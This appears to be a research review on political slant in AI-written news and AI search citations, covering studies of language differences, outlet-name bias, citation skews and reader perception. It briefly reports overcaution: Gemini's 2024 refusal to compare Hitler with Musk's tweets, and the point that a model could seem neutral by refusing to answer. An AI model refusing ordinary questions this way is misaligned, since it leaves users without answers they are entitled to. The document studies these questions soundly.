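Nadeem and colleagues report that models, GPT versions in particular, took more authoritarian positions on the Political Compass test in Pakistani languages than in English. The results for headlines either concern Urdu or don't specify a language, so they provide little evidence about whether a model writes differently in Sindhi and Pashto.

The paper's sample headlines suggest that the setting and the force of the wording might change with the language, even when the model is prompted to take the same stance. When prompted to oppose abortion, Claude wrote in Urdu about a global conference that called abortion a human tragedy. In Sindhi it wrote that the Sindh Assembly had agreed on a resolution against abortion, and in Punjabi it called abortion the murder of innocent lives. These few examples can't show whether such differences occur regularly.

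Even a consistent difference between languages might come from the prompts, which don't always define the two sides the same way. In the paper's English list of positions, the "proponent" side on blasphemy laws supports reforming them, but in the Urdu prompt the same side strongly supports strict blasphemy laws. On policing, proponents support police reform and monitoring in the Urdu prompt, but a strong system for security and law in the Pashto, Punjabi and Sindhi prompts. An unbiased model that followed these instructions would write different headlines in Urdu and Pashto.

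The measuring tools may favour some languages as well. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that their programs for detecting names and sentiment were trained mainly on English and may miss local expressions. Native speakers checked 2,200 headlines for language quality, but not for slant, and found nearly all correct and meaningful. The paper describes these headlines as a 20% sample, though they make up only about 0.5% of the total.

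### Reports of the same event

In reports of events such as wars and protests, unlike coverage of an issue such as gun control, slant often depends on whom the writer presents as acting and whom as suffering. If a rent protest in Millford ends in violence, one headline might read "Police shoot two protesters dead in Millford" and another "Two dead after Millford protest turns violent". Both may be accurate, but only the first identifies who fired.

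There is little direct evidence on how models handle this. Bang's four events were the Black Lives Matter movement, the Hong Kong protests, the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the dispute between South Korea and Japan over the Liancourt Rocks. The researchers chose not to measure stance on these events because people hold too many different positions on them, and sorting those positions into two sides would have been an imposition. They planned to analyse only framing, and they report no findings for any individual event.

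Their results suggest that a model's background can affect which country it writes about. Jais featured the United Arab Emirates prominently in 64% of topics. Most of the other models concentrated on the United States, even on topics not tied to any country. But Yi, from a Chinese developer, focused on China on only one topic, drug prices, so a model doesn't always favour its home country.

Researchers have studied human-written accounts of the same events more closely than model-written ones. *Beyond the Battlefield* (2025) found that news outlets in different regions differed in whom they portrayed as assailants and victims in the Israel–Palestine conflict. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) examines how Wikipedia's language editions describe the same wars, and whether an edition portrays its own side differently from the enemy. Language models learn from text of this kind, so they could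 reproduce such differences. Neither study tests whether they do, and España-Bonet's comparison of ChatGPT's articles across languages used general subjects instead of a fixed set of events.

A proper test would give a model the same facts in each language and ask for a report. Without supplied facts, differences between the Russian and Ukrainian versions could reflect what the model learned about the war in each language. Coders could then record which side the report names as responsible for each death, whose statement comes first and which facts are missing. These details are easier to compare between languages than tone, which usually requires a classifier that works equally well in all of them. Native speakers would also need to check that the prompts match, because calling an armed group "fighters" in one language and "terrorists" in another would slant the report.

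## Which news outlets deployed AI systems cite

An AI search system, such as Perplexity or ChatGPT with web search, looks up web pages and writes an answer with links to some of them. These answers differ from news articles because they respond to a user's question and contain no interviews, but they show how products that people use select sources, which experiments on generated articles mostly don't measure. If a system answered every question about the Millford rent limit with a link to the outlet behind Version A, it would send its users to one side's account, even if its own sentences were neutral.

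### Citations by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed about 24,000 conversations from AI Search Arena, a platform where users put a question to two AI search models and pick the better answer. The conversations took place over seven weeks from March to May 2025 and involved twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. News outlets accounted for 9% of the 366,087 links in the answers.

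Yang based each outlet's political leaning on who shared its stories among over 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to US voter records. The scores run from −1, for outlets shared mostly by Democrats, to +1, for outlets shared mostly by Republicans. Yang counted scores below −0.33 as left, scores above 0.33 as right and the rest as centre. For quality, Yang used a separate rating from 0 to 1 that combines the judgements of several rating services and fact-checkers, with 0.5 as the dividing line.

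| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre | 85.2% | 75.2% | 72.8% |
| Right | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High quality | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Twenty most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

The paper probably swaps the centre figures for Google and Perplexity, because the shares add up to about 100% only if the two are switched. The error would not affect the main result.

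OpenAI's models cited left-leaning outlets about 48 times as often as right-leaning ones, Google's about 33 times and Perplexity's about 20 times, which Yang describes as a pronounced liberal bias. OpenAI's ratio is the highest because its models almost never cited right-leaning outlets, even though they also had the smallest share of left-leaning citations. 35% of their news citations went to two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press.

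The result also depends on the scale, which places The New York Times, CNN and The Guardian in the centre. AllSides rates The Guardian as left-leaning, and a narrower centre would have produced a larger left share. Scores based on US voters are also weak evidence of how foreign outlets lean. The scale counts the Chinese web portal Sina as left, along with El País, Le Monde and the Russian business outlet RBC. The last three are among the five left-leaning outlets in OpenAI's twenty most cited.

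To check whether users' questions explained the pattern, Yang ran a regression on 9,098 English-language answers that cited at least one news outlet. The regression controlled for the topic and purpose of the question, the user's country, the length of the answer and other factors. The baseline was still 18.5% left-leaning and 2.5% right-leaning, and no topic made a significant difference to the left-leaning share. Yang concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the systems. However, most of the questions were about subjects such as technology or entertainment, so the data offer little evidence of how the systems answer political questions, such as one on rent control. Neither the leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets predicted which answer users preferred.

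### A rightward skew in Iceland

A study from Iceland found a skew in the opposite direction. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union (EU). The university was preparing to relaunch it before a referendum on resuming talks to join the EU. The service used Google's Gemini models, which searched the web to answer 287 questions about the debate.

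The researchers used a national survey to measure the political skew of each Icelandic outlet's audience, subtracting the share of readers on the left from the share on the right. They could match 153 of the system's references to surveyed outlets, and 57% of these were to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The average skew was +0.17, compared with roughly zero for the whole population. The system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

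These figures can't be compared directly with Yang's, because Yang's cut-offs count a wide range of scores as centrist and the Icelandic measure is relative to the national average. All 153 references are to just nine outlets, so a change in how often the system cited one or two of them could shift the result considerably.

The skew vanished when the researchers asked the same model the same questions a few days later with a nearly identical prompt. The average was −0.01, and RÚV received 50 of the 1,183 citations. In the first run, the model had written its own list of references, whereas in the second it had to return its links in a fixed format. The researchers also traced redirected links to their final pages only in the second run, so part of the difference may come from how they counted. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources depends on the entire configuration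 of a system, not on the model and prompt alone.

Yang's results look more stable in this respect. Models from the same company cited very similar sets of outlets even with different settings (cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.99), while similarities between models from different companies were 0.11 to 0.58. Still, the Icelandic result is a good reason not to describe a model as left-leaning or right-leaning based on one run.

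### The base-rate problem

Even a stable skew in citations doesn't show that a model prefers one side. Suppose a search for the Millford vote finds six articles from left-leaning outlets, three from centrist ones and one from a right-leaning one. A model that picked among them at random would cite the left six times as often as the right. The relevant measure is therefore

selection ratio = (left citations / right citations) ÷ (left articles found / right articles found)

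If the model picked at random, the ratio would be 1. If it cited the left twelve times as often as the right, the ratio would be 2, and the model would be adding its own skew. Neither Yang nor Einarsson and colleagues compare the cited pages with those the search found but the model didn't cite, so the ratio can't be calculated from their data.

Several things influence what a model has to choose from:

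- **The search index.** Conventional search engines show a similar skew. Yang cites audits in which Google displayed more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets. In another study that Yang describes, Jaidka and Furniturewala sent over 80,000 queries to Google News and to a search tool built on GPT-4o, and the AI tool's sources were slightly less left-leaning than Google's.
- **Crawler blocks.** Publishers can ask AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives Measuring Propaganda in LLM Citations* (2026), a report from a US think tank, refers to data on which news sites do so. If left-leaning papers blocked crawlers more often than right-leaning ones, an even-handed model would cite more right-leaning outlets, and the reverse.
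- **Licensing deals.** Before Yang's data begin, OpenAI had signed content deals with publishers including the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Time and the owner of El País. All four outlets are among the six that its models cited most. The deals may explain some of those citations, although Yang's data can't show how much.
- **Reliability.** Developers may have a system favour outlets that rating services consider accurate. If those services give right-leaning outlets lower marks on average, the system will cite fewer of them without using political leaning at all.

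One way to reduce the problem is to give every model the same list of outlets. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) does this with ten outlets from across the political spectrum. It reports that ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN, and seldom cited the Washington Examiner, the New York Post or Fox News. But about 25% of ChatGPT's citations, 62.5% of Claude's and 99.4% of Gemini's were to sources not on the list. The listed outlets also differed in reputation, so the test can't separate its effect from that of politics.

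### The same articles under different names

Experiments can control what a model has to choose from. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, collected 1,340 pairs of news passages from 2024. Each pair covered the same event, with one passage from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet according to AllSides. A model received a question that both passages could answer and had to cite exactly one of them. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and measured the skew as

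citation preference index = (left − right) / (left + right) × 100%

where "left" and "right" are the numbers of citations to passages from each side. A model that cited the left 55 times out of 100 would score 10%.

The researchers then removed the outlets' names, and in a third version swapped them, so that a passage from Fox Business might carry CNN Business's name. The index for the third version is still based on which outlet wrote the passage, so a positive score means that the model more often cited the passage written by a left-leaning outlet, even though it carried a right-leaning outlet's name.

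The three versions can be used to estimate how much the text and the name each contribute. If the two effects add up, the score with real names is the text effect plus the name effect, and the score with swapped names is the text effect minus the name effect. Half the sum of the two scores is therefore the text effect, and half the difference is the name effect. The last two columns of the table give these estimates, calculated from the published scores.

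| Model | Real names | No names | Swapped names | Text effect | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

All five models modestly favoured left-leaning outlets when shown the outlets' real names. The largest score, 10.6, means about 55 left citations in every 100. This skew is far smaller than Yang found, which suggests that much of the skew in deployed systems arises before the model chooses between two comparable articles. However, the two studies also used different models, and Yang's systems could cite centrist outlets, which Dai's team left out.

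Dai and colleagues conclude that the outlet's name causes the skew. That is clearly true of the Llama and Qwen models. For GPT-4o, the passage's text had almost twice as much effect as the outlet's name, and the model still favoured passages from left-leaning outlets when they were labelled with the names of right-leaning ones. The reason is unclear. Human raters compared 50 of the pairs and found both passages equally relevant in 94% of them, so relevance is an unlikely explanation, but the left-leaning outlets' passages may have been clearer or closer to GPT-4o's own style.

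Six conventional ranking programs, which order articles by how well they match a question, showed little preference on the same pairs, scoring between −2.8 and 1.6. So when articles from both sides are available, the language model adds a skew that these programs don't.

The wording of the question mattered more than the names. Dai and colleagues also had GPT-4o write questions from only the left-leaning or only the right-leaning passage in each pair. GPT-4o's index was 24.4 with questions from the left-leaning passages and −6.7 with questions from the right-leaning ones. Some of this difference is due to relevance, because a question written from one passage usually matches that passage better.

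Dai and colleagues say the effect of names persists with these questions, but when the questions lean right, their figures support this for only three of the models. The effect reversed for Llama 3.1 (−3.7) and GPT-4o mini (−1.6), which were somewhat more likely to cite a passage if it carried a right-leaning outlet's name. GPT-4o mini's reversal is small enough to be chance. Llama's is larger, and it looks more like matching the outlet to the question than a fixed preference for the left.

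### Which outlets models trust

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used a larger experiment to examine where such preferences might come from. It tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 mini, Phi-4 and several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The researchers gave each model two news stories with the same meaning, attached a different outlet's name to each and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Because the stories were equivalent and the researchers balanced their order, a consistent choice had to come from the name.

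The larger models had strong preferences and ranked the outlets similarly. They tended to rank left-leaning and centrist outlets above right-leaning ones. The smaller models were closer to indifferent.

The researchers then gave models three real articles about each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and had them choose one. The models chose the right-leaning articles less often even when they couldn't see the outlets' names, and showing the names widened the gap. When a right-leaning article carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, the models chose it more often. Both the text and the outlet's name therefore affected the models' choices, as in Dai's experiment.

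Khan and colleagues instructed models not to favour any source, but this had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Dai and colleagues tried two similar instructions, and in nearly every case the models cited left-leaning sources more often than they had without them.

Khan and colleagues also asked the models directly which outlets were better. The answers matched the models' choices between stories for some models but not others, so a model's answer to this question doesn't reliably predict which outlets it will cite.

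Other results suggest that reputation plays a large part. When the researchers repeated the test with academic papers, the models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% for computer vision papers, so they evidently associate a source with what it is known for. Their news rankings could work the same way, especially since the researchers asked about journalistic standards, and answering from an outlet's reputation is roughly what that question calls for.

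Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appears next to the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Outlets that appeared more often did not always rank higher. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. Two models built on the same Llama base model had markedly different preferences after further training by different developers, so later training can change a model's preferences. The researchers don't identify the underlying cause of the rankings.

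### Recognising an outlet's politics

A model can favor an outlet for its politics only if it can identify them. In Dai's study, GPT-4o identified an outlet's political side 99.8% of the time from the name alone, but only 63.6% of the time from the text of an article.

Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how much this knowledge affects a model's reading of an article. They had models label articles as left (−1), centre (0) or right (+1), once without an outlet's name and once with each of nine names. For each article they calculated

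prediction shift = label with the name − label without it

If a model labels Version B as centre when no outlet is named and as right when it carries Fox News's name, the shift is +1. All six main models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, tended to move their labels towards the named outlet's side.

Invented outlet names had similar effects. Park and Kim made up names by combining parts of real ones, such as "Millennial Times", and had GPT-4.1 suggest others. With the combined names, Qwen2.5 72B shifted by an average of −0.28 for left-sounding outlets and +0.45 for right-sounding ones. The four other models in this test also shifted in the expected directions, though Phi-4 did not respond to the right-sounding names that GPT-4.1 had suggested. Fame can't explain these results because the outlets don't exist, so the models must have inferred a political side from the words in the names.

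Park and Kim's labels show that a model judge should not see the outlet's name when it rates the slant of a text. They don't show which outlet a model would cite, because a model can recognise an outlet's slant without preferring that outlet. Similarly, a reader who expects an article from Fox News to lean right may enjoy Fox News, avoid it or have no opinion.

Outlet names also affected summaries. When Park and Kim attached an outlet's name to an article, the share of people and organisations mentioned negatively in Mistral Small's summary rose or fell by an average of 16 percentage points. Because this average combines increases and decreases, it doesn't indicate a political direction. Some change would occur even without a name, because the models' settings allowed their wording to vary from one summary to the next.

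### Separating politics from reputation

A model that cites The New York Times instead of Breitbart may favour the left, or it may favour well-known papers with good ratings. The two explanations predict the same choice for this pair, but they differ for others:

| Choice between two outlets with the same text | If the model prefers the left | If the model prefers good ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right, equally well rated | Left | No preference |
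| Poorly rated left, well-rated right | Left | Right |
| Poorly rated left, well-rated left | No preference | Well rated |

The second row is the most useful, because the two explanations predict opposite choices. Researchers can test for a preference for famous outlets in the same way, using audience size instead of ratings. They would also need to vary the request, because a model might favour one outlet when asked for the best journalism and another when just asked to answer a question.

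None of the experiments above makes these comparisons. Dai's team matched articles by event but didn't match outlets by rating. Park and Kim chose their nine outlets from among the most visited news sites, which limits differences in fame but not in reliability. Khan and colleagues replaced outlets' names with credentials such as their age or number of followers, and found that these affected the models' choices, sometimes inconsistently. Giving two invented outlets identical credentials and opposite politics would isolate the effect of politics.

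Research on Wikipedia shows that political leaning can also be separated from reliability in real citations. Dolan (2025), in *Wikipedia's news sources show a moderate liberal leaning*, describes a study which found that the news outlets cited in English Wikipedia lean moderately liberal, and that this pattern appears to persist after accounting for their factual reliability. Applying this method to AI search would show whether reliability explains the shortage of right-leaning outlets in Yang's data, but the answer would depend on the reliability ratings. If raters marked down right-leaning outlets partly because of their politics, a model with the same bias would appear to choose outlets on reliability alone.

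## What human readers perceive

A slant that only software can detect may not matter much to news readers. Readers can recognise deliberate slant. Annotators for *Through the LLM Looking Glass* identified the intended bias of model-written articles 75% of the time. Slant that nobody requested is usually fainter, and the most direct evidence on whether readers notice it comes from a very small study.

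### Eleven articles in three versions

Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, picked eleven human-written articles from a collection of 2023 and 2024 news. GPT-4o edited each article, usually making small changes, and also wrote its own article on the same topic. The researchers removed formatting that would have revealed which texts came from GPT-4o, such as stray asterisks, and showed the texts in random order to a convenience sample of six people.

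The six raters scored each text from −3 to +3 on five scales. On the political scale, −3 meant left-leaning and +3 right-leaning. On the race and gender scales, −3 meant hostility to a group and +3 meant support for it, for example through quotations from the people affected. The other two scales covered tone and how factual the text seemed. The table shows how ratings on three of the scales changed from the human version to GPT-4o's, with medians in the last two columns.

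| Scale | GPT-4o's role | Average change | Originals rated below zero | Originals rated above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Editor | −0.008 | +0.708 | −0.750 |
| Political | Writer | −0.106 | +0.250 | −1.000 |
| Race | Editor | +0.312 | +0.750 | −0.125 |
| Race | Writer | +0.230 | +1.000 | −0.417 |
| Factuality | Editor | +0.297 | +1.250 | +0.300 |
| Factuality | Writer | −0.405 | +0.750 | −0.917 |

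Kaeberlein and Alikanhi conclude that GPT-4o moves text towards neutrality but leans slightly left when it writes by itself. The lean is so small that a change in one rater's mood could have produced it. If all six people rated all eleven pairs, the average of −0.106 amounts to a total of about seven points over 66 comparisons.

The evidence for a move towards neutrality is better but still weak. Left-leaning articles moved right and right-leaning ones moved left, whether GPT-4o edited or wrote. Some of this would happen even if GPT-4o had changed nothing, because an article that six people happen to rate as unusually slanted will tend to get a milder rating next time. Only two of the twenty changes in the paper's full results are statistically significant by the usual test, and chance alone would produce about one. They are the rightward move of left-leaning articles after editing and the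 drop in factuality when GPT-4o rewrote articles that had seemed factual.

The researchers also warn that neutrality can weaken critical perspectives, especially on human rights. They found that articles supportive of racial minorities scored lower after GPT-4o rewrote or edited them, which they interpret as a loss of relevant voices. Neither drop is statistically significant, and the paper doesn't report how many people each version quoted. Articles hostile to minorities changed more, becoming more favourable to them.

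There is still reason to worry that a more neutral edit can hide what happened. Suppose a Millford article quotes three tenants whose landlord cut off their heating, and a model changes this to "some residents have raised concerns about conditions". The edit is more neutral in tone, but it leaves out both the heating and the landlord. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi add that readers found edited articles slightly more factual than the originals, so a calmer style might make a doubtful claim more convincing.

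### Where the readers and the detector disagreed

The researchers gave the same texts to an automatic scorer adapted from the Media Bias Detector. Its political ratings matched the readers' for 21.2% of the texts, which would be 7 of 33. If a match meant choosing the same point on a seven-point scale, guessing would match about 14% of the time and near misses would count as failures, so the low figure would be weaker evidence against the scorer than it seems.

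The scorer was fairly accurate on right-leaning articles but rated almost every article that readers considered neutral as left-leaning. It also gave the same rating to an article that dismissed sexism and racism as fictional and one that condemned them, so its ratings may have depended on the articles' wording rather than their arguments.

This may also explain the leftward shift that classifiers found in generated articles. If a classifier rates neutral prose as left-leaning, a model that removes slant from the news will seem to push it left, even in a paired comparison. But six readers are too few to overturn results from thousands of articles. They may have shared political views that made left-leaning articles look neutral to them, and they read articles by GPT-4o, not by the 2023 models with the largest shifts.

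### Ten thousand raters of political answers

A much larger study measured how Americans perceive models' answers to political questions, though it did not test news articles. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that 10,007 people then made 180,126 evaluations, comparing answers head to head without knowing which models had written them.

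One question was whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and raters considered its answer left-leaning. Google's model gave strong arguments for both sides when prompted to be neutral. A reporter can cover an execution without answering this question.

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans perceived a stronger slant. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models seemed the furthest left, with a perceived slant four times that of Google's. Raters' average scores for Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased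 AI Models* reports that Gemini's answers seemed unslanted on 21 topics, left-leaning on six and right-leaning on three.

The order changed in a later run with models released by late summer 2025. In Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*, xAI's Grok has the most left-leaning score, and Gemini is the only major model without a noticeable left slant. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models shown.

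The Democrats' ratings are the strongest part of this evidence. Partisans tend to see neutral coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This effect could explain why Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but it would lead Democrats to see a neutral answer as leaning right. Democrats still saw many answers as leaning left, which suggests that something in the text caused that perception. Their ratings don't show that they found the answers unfair, because a Democrat can recognise an argument as left-wing and agree with it.

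When the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance, raters saw less slant. Polarization Research Lab reports that this effect was strongest among Republicans. Raters also considered the neutral answers better and trusted them more. These answers used words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides" more often, so it is unclear how much of the change in perception came from cautious wording and how much from the arguments themselves.

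### Changing the words or changing the frame

*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst) tested wording and framing in two separate experiments. Both used ten opinion headlines with short descriptions from MSNBC, a left-leaning US broadcaster. A pilot group of conservatives had trusted these ten least out of twenty. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote them for each experiment. In the first, it could only replace charged words with milder ones. In the second, it could rephrase whole sentences to lower the emotional intensity and suit "a conservative communication style".

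| Version | Headline |
|---|---|
| Original | Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate |
| Milder words | Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate |
| New frame | Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination |

Participants rated each headline after seeing either the original or a rewritten version, chosen at random. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data. The first experiment, in April 2025, included 176 conservatives. The second, in July 2025, included 176 conservatives and 172 liberals.

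The researchers also had o3-mini simulate the participants. They gave it each person's age, gender, race and attitudes, one person at a time, and had it rate the same headlines. The table shows how much rewriting changed the conservatives' ratings. The scale for perceived bias ran from 0 to 6, and the other two scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Milder words, people | Milder words, simulated | New frame, people | New frame, simulated |
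|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.50 |

Milder words had no detectable effect on people. Reframing the headlines made conservatives trust them more, see less bias in them and be more willing to consider their perspective. The gains were modest, about a third of a point on trust. Liberals also trusted the reframed headlines slightly more (+0.16). Feroz and Kunst conclude that perceived bias depends mainly on how an argument is framed and not on individual words.

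Reframing may have changed the factual claims as well as the slant. The original headline states that Trump's policy permits discrimination, whereas the new one reports that unnamed people view it that way. When a separate group of conservatives compared the originals with the reframed versions, they judged in 38.1% of cases that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed, although the prompt prohibited this. The figure for milder words was 24%. The main results held after the researchers controlled for how similar in meaning people found the two versions. Even so, some of the increase in trust may have come from weakening the claim rather than from presenting the same claim more fairly.

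The prompt also aimed at conservative readers rather than neutrality, so the experiment shows that a model can make liberal headlines more acceptable to conservatives, but not that the results are free of slant. All ten were opinion headlines from one liberal outlet, and readers of a headline have little besides its wording to judge by. Reframing might have less effect on full articles, or on conservative headlines shown to liberals.

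The simulated readers were much too sensitive. They responded to the milder words as if these made a real difference, and they overestimated how much the new frame would reduce perceived bias. Five other OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, made the same errors. GPT-5 produced the largest overestimates on three of the four measures in the second experiment, so newer models were not necessarily more accurate. Three models also predicted that liberals would react badly to the new frame, but real liberals did not. However, for trust, averaged over liberals and conservatives, the gap between o3-mini's simulated readers and real ones was small enough to be due to chance.

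People's trust depended far more on whether they had seen the topic in the news. In the first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in familiarity raised trust by 0.87 points, compared with 0.03 for o3-mini's simulated readers. A model judge that weights word choice as heavily as these models did could report a slant that conservative readers of the two versions would not notice.

### What a perception score measures

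How texts are presented affects what readers notice. Participants in the milder-words experiment never saw both versions of a headline. When Feroz and Kunst showed both versions side by side to another 100 conservatives, these raters scored the milder ones as less biased (59.4 against 63.1 out of 100). People making head-to-head comparisons, like those in Hall's study, can probably detect slant that they would miss when reading a single text. Such comparisons are a good way to rank models but may exaggerate what an ordinary reader would notice.

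A score also depends on who the readers are. Suppose landlords rate a fair report on the Millford vote as leaning 0.3 points towards tenants, and tenants rate it as leaning 0.3 points towards landlords. A panel with equal numbers of each would average zero. A panel of 70 landlords and 30 tenants would average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.12 points towards tenants for the same article. As with coders, reporting each side's average separately avoids this problem.

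People may not separate slant from general approval. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked participants whether they approved of an AI answer, whether it was biased, whether it was fair and whether it included their view. The ratings correlated strongly. Earlier research on news credibility similarly found that readers' judgements of accuracy, fairness and completeness largely reflect a single overall impression.

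One of Hall's more encouraging findings is that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. This may mean that people want neutral answers. But they would also give these ratings if they tend to call an answer unslanted because they like it, whether or not they want neutrality.

Knowing that a machine wrote a text can also change how readers judge it. *Without journalists, there is no journalism*, a 2026 review of AI in the media, finds that readers can hardly tell automated news in an objective style from journalists' work. It also reports that when a text is less objective, readers trust an automated version less than a journalist's. Labeling articles as machine-written might therefore matter most where slant is most likely. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi hid which texts came from GPT-4o, but participants in Stray's study knew they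 were rating AI answers. If members of one party distrust AI more than members of the other, they may give even a balanced answer a lower rating. To separate this distrust from reactions to the text itself, researchers could give readers from both parties the same article with either a journalist's or a machine's byline.

### Approval from both sides as a standard

Stray and colleagues propose to define neutrality by approval. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the approval that a text receives from two opposing groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They first set aside any text that another text could beat with one group without losing approval from the other. From the remaining texts, they choose the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. They call the result the point of maximum equal approval. With invented figures for four reports on the Millford vote, the choice looks like this:

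| Report | Tenants' approval | Landlords' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Version B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Report with both sides' case | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| One-line notice of the vote | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The one-line notice has the smallest gap, but both groups prefer the report that presents both sides' case, so that report wins. If perceived slant were the only measure, the notice might win instead. Stray and colleagues make a similar criticism of Hall's study, pointing out that a model could appear unslanted simply by refusing to answer.

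They tested the idea with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues, again using answers to questions rather than news. The models included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. Answers with one short paragraph for each side most often came closest to equal approval from both sides. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and people's approval of them was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side. Without special instructions, all the models except Grok got more approval from liberals. Grok had seemed the furthest left in Hall's 2025 run, but that run used an earlier version of Grok and a different measure.

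The case for such a standard is strongest in disputes about values. No evidence can establish whether tenants' security should outweigh owners' rights, so no judge can have the correct answer. The standard doesn't need a left–right scale, so researchers could apply it in Pakistan or Iceland with whatever sides exist there. Stray and colleagues also argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep a source trusted by people who disagree, and that approval measures this directly. Hall adds that AI companies have been using their own models to rate their models' neutrality, and that these ratings often differ from the public's.

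Facts pose an obvious difficulty because a report can gain one side's approval by presenting a well-established finding that the side rejects as if it were doubtful. Hall recalls that in February 2024, Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more. He accepts that a model should take a position when the evidence is overwhelming, and Harrison quotes him calling neutrality "not a panacea". Stray's team avoided the problem by choosing issues that depend on values, but news articles constantly mix facts with values. A report on the Millford limit, for example, has to cover how rent limits affect building. Greater trust is also no benefit if the text is wrong, and Feroz and Kunst warn that their reframing could also make a false headline more acceptable.

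An article that two sides both accept can also leave out other views. In Entman's example of news before the Gulf War, supporters of early war and supporters of sanctions might both have approved of reports that hardly mentioned negotiation. Hall similarly concedes that neutral answers may favour the status quo. What both sides accept also changes over time, so the same article could later become slanted.

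The greatest weakness of reader ratings for news is that readers, like coders and model judges, can't notice the omission of a fact they have never heard of. Researchers could check for this by asking readers to rate an article twice, first after reading it and again after seeing the notes it was based on. If only the landlords' approval of a Millford report fell the second time, that would suggest an omission had favoured the tenants.

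## The same models' stated preferences set beside their articles

Yoo and Shin gave seven models a forced-choice test on 31 topics before having them write news on the same topics. Comparing the two sets of results can show whether a model's answers predict the slant of its articles. Only if they do can a newsroom quickly choose a model by asking several models political questions and taking the one with the most balanced answers.

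### Strong preferences and weaker slant

For each topic, the researchers drew three pairs of opposing statements from the collection that also supplied the interview remarks. They presented each pair twelve times, combining the three wordings of the question with four versions of the pair, in which each side's statement was either explicit or implicit. Each model therefore made 1,116 choices, but about only 93 pairs. The models were not asked to act as reporters in this test.

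The table compares the models' choices with their articles. The third column, calculated from the published counts, leaves out neutral articles because the forced choice had no neutral option. The minority score measures how much more often a model sides with an outnumbered left than with an outnumbered right.

| Model | Left statement chosen | Left share of left and right articles | Minority score |
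|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 51% | −0.008 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 52% | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 95% | 64% | 0.254 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 51% | 0.025 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 58% | 0.161 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73% | 54% | 0.063 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49% | 53% | 0.071 |

The models' stated preferences and their articles mostly lean the same way. Six of the seven models usually chose the left statement, and all seven wrote more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. But no model in the group stated right-wing opinions, so the data can't show whether such a model would write right-leaning news. The agreement could also come from the shared material. If GPT-3.5 made the left-wing statements more persuasive, that would affect both the choices and the articles.

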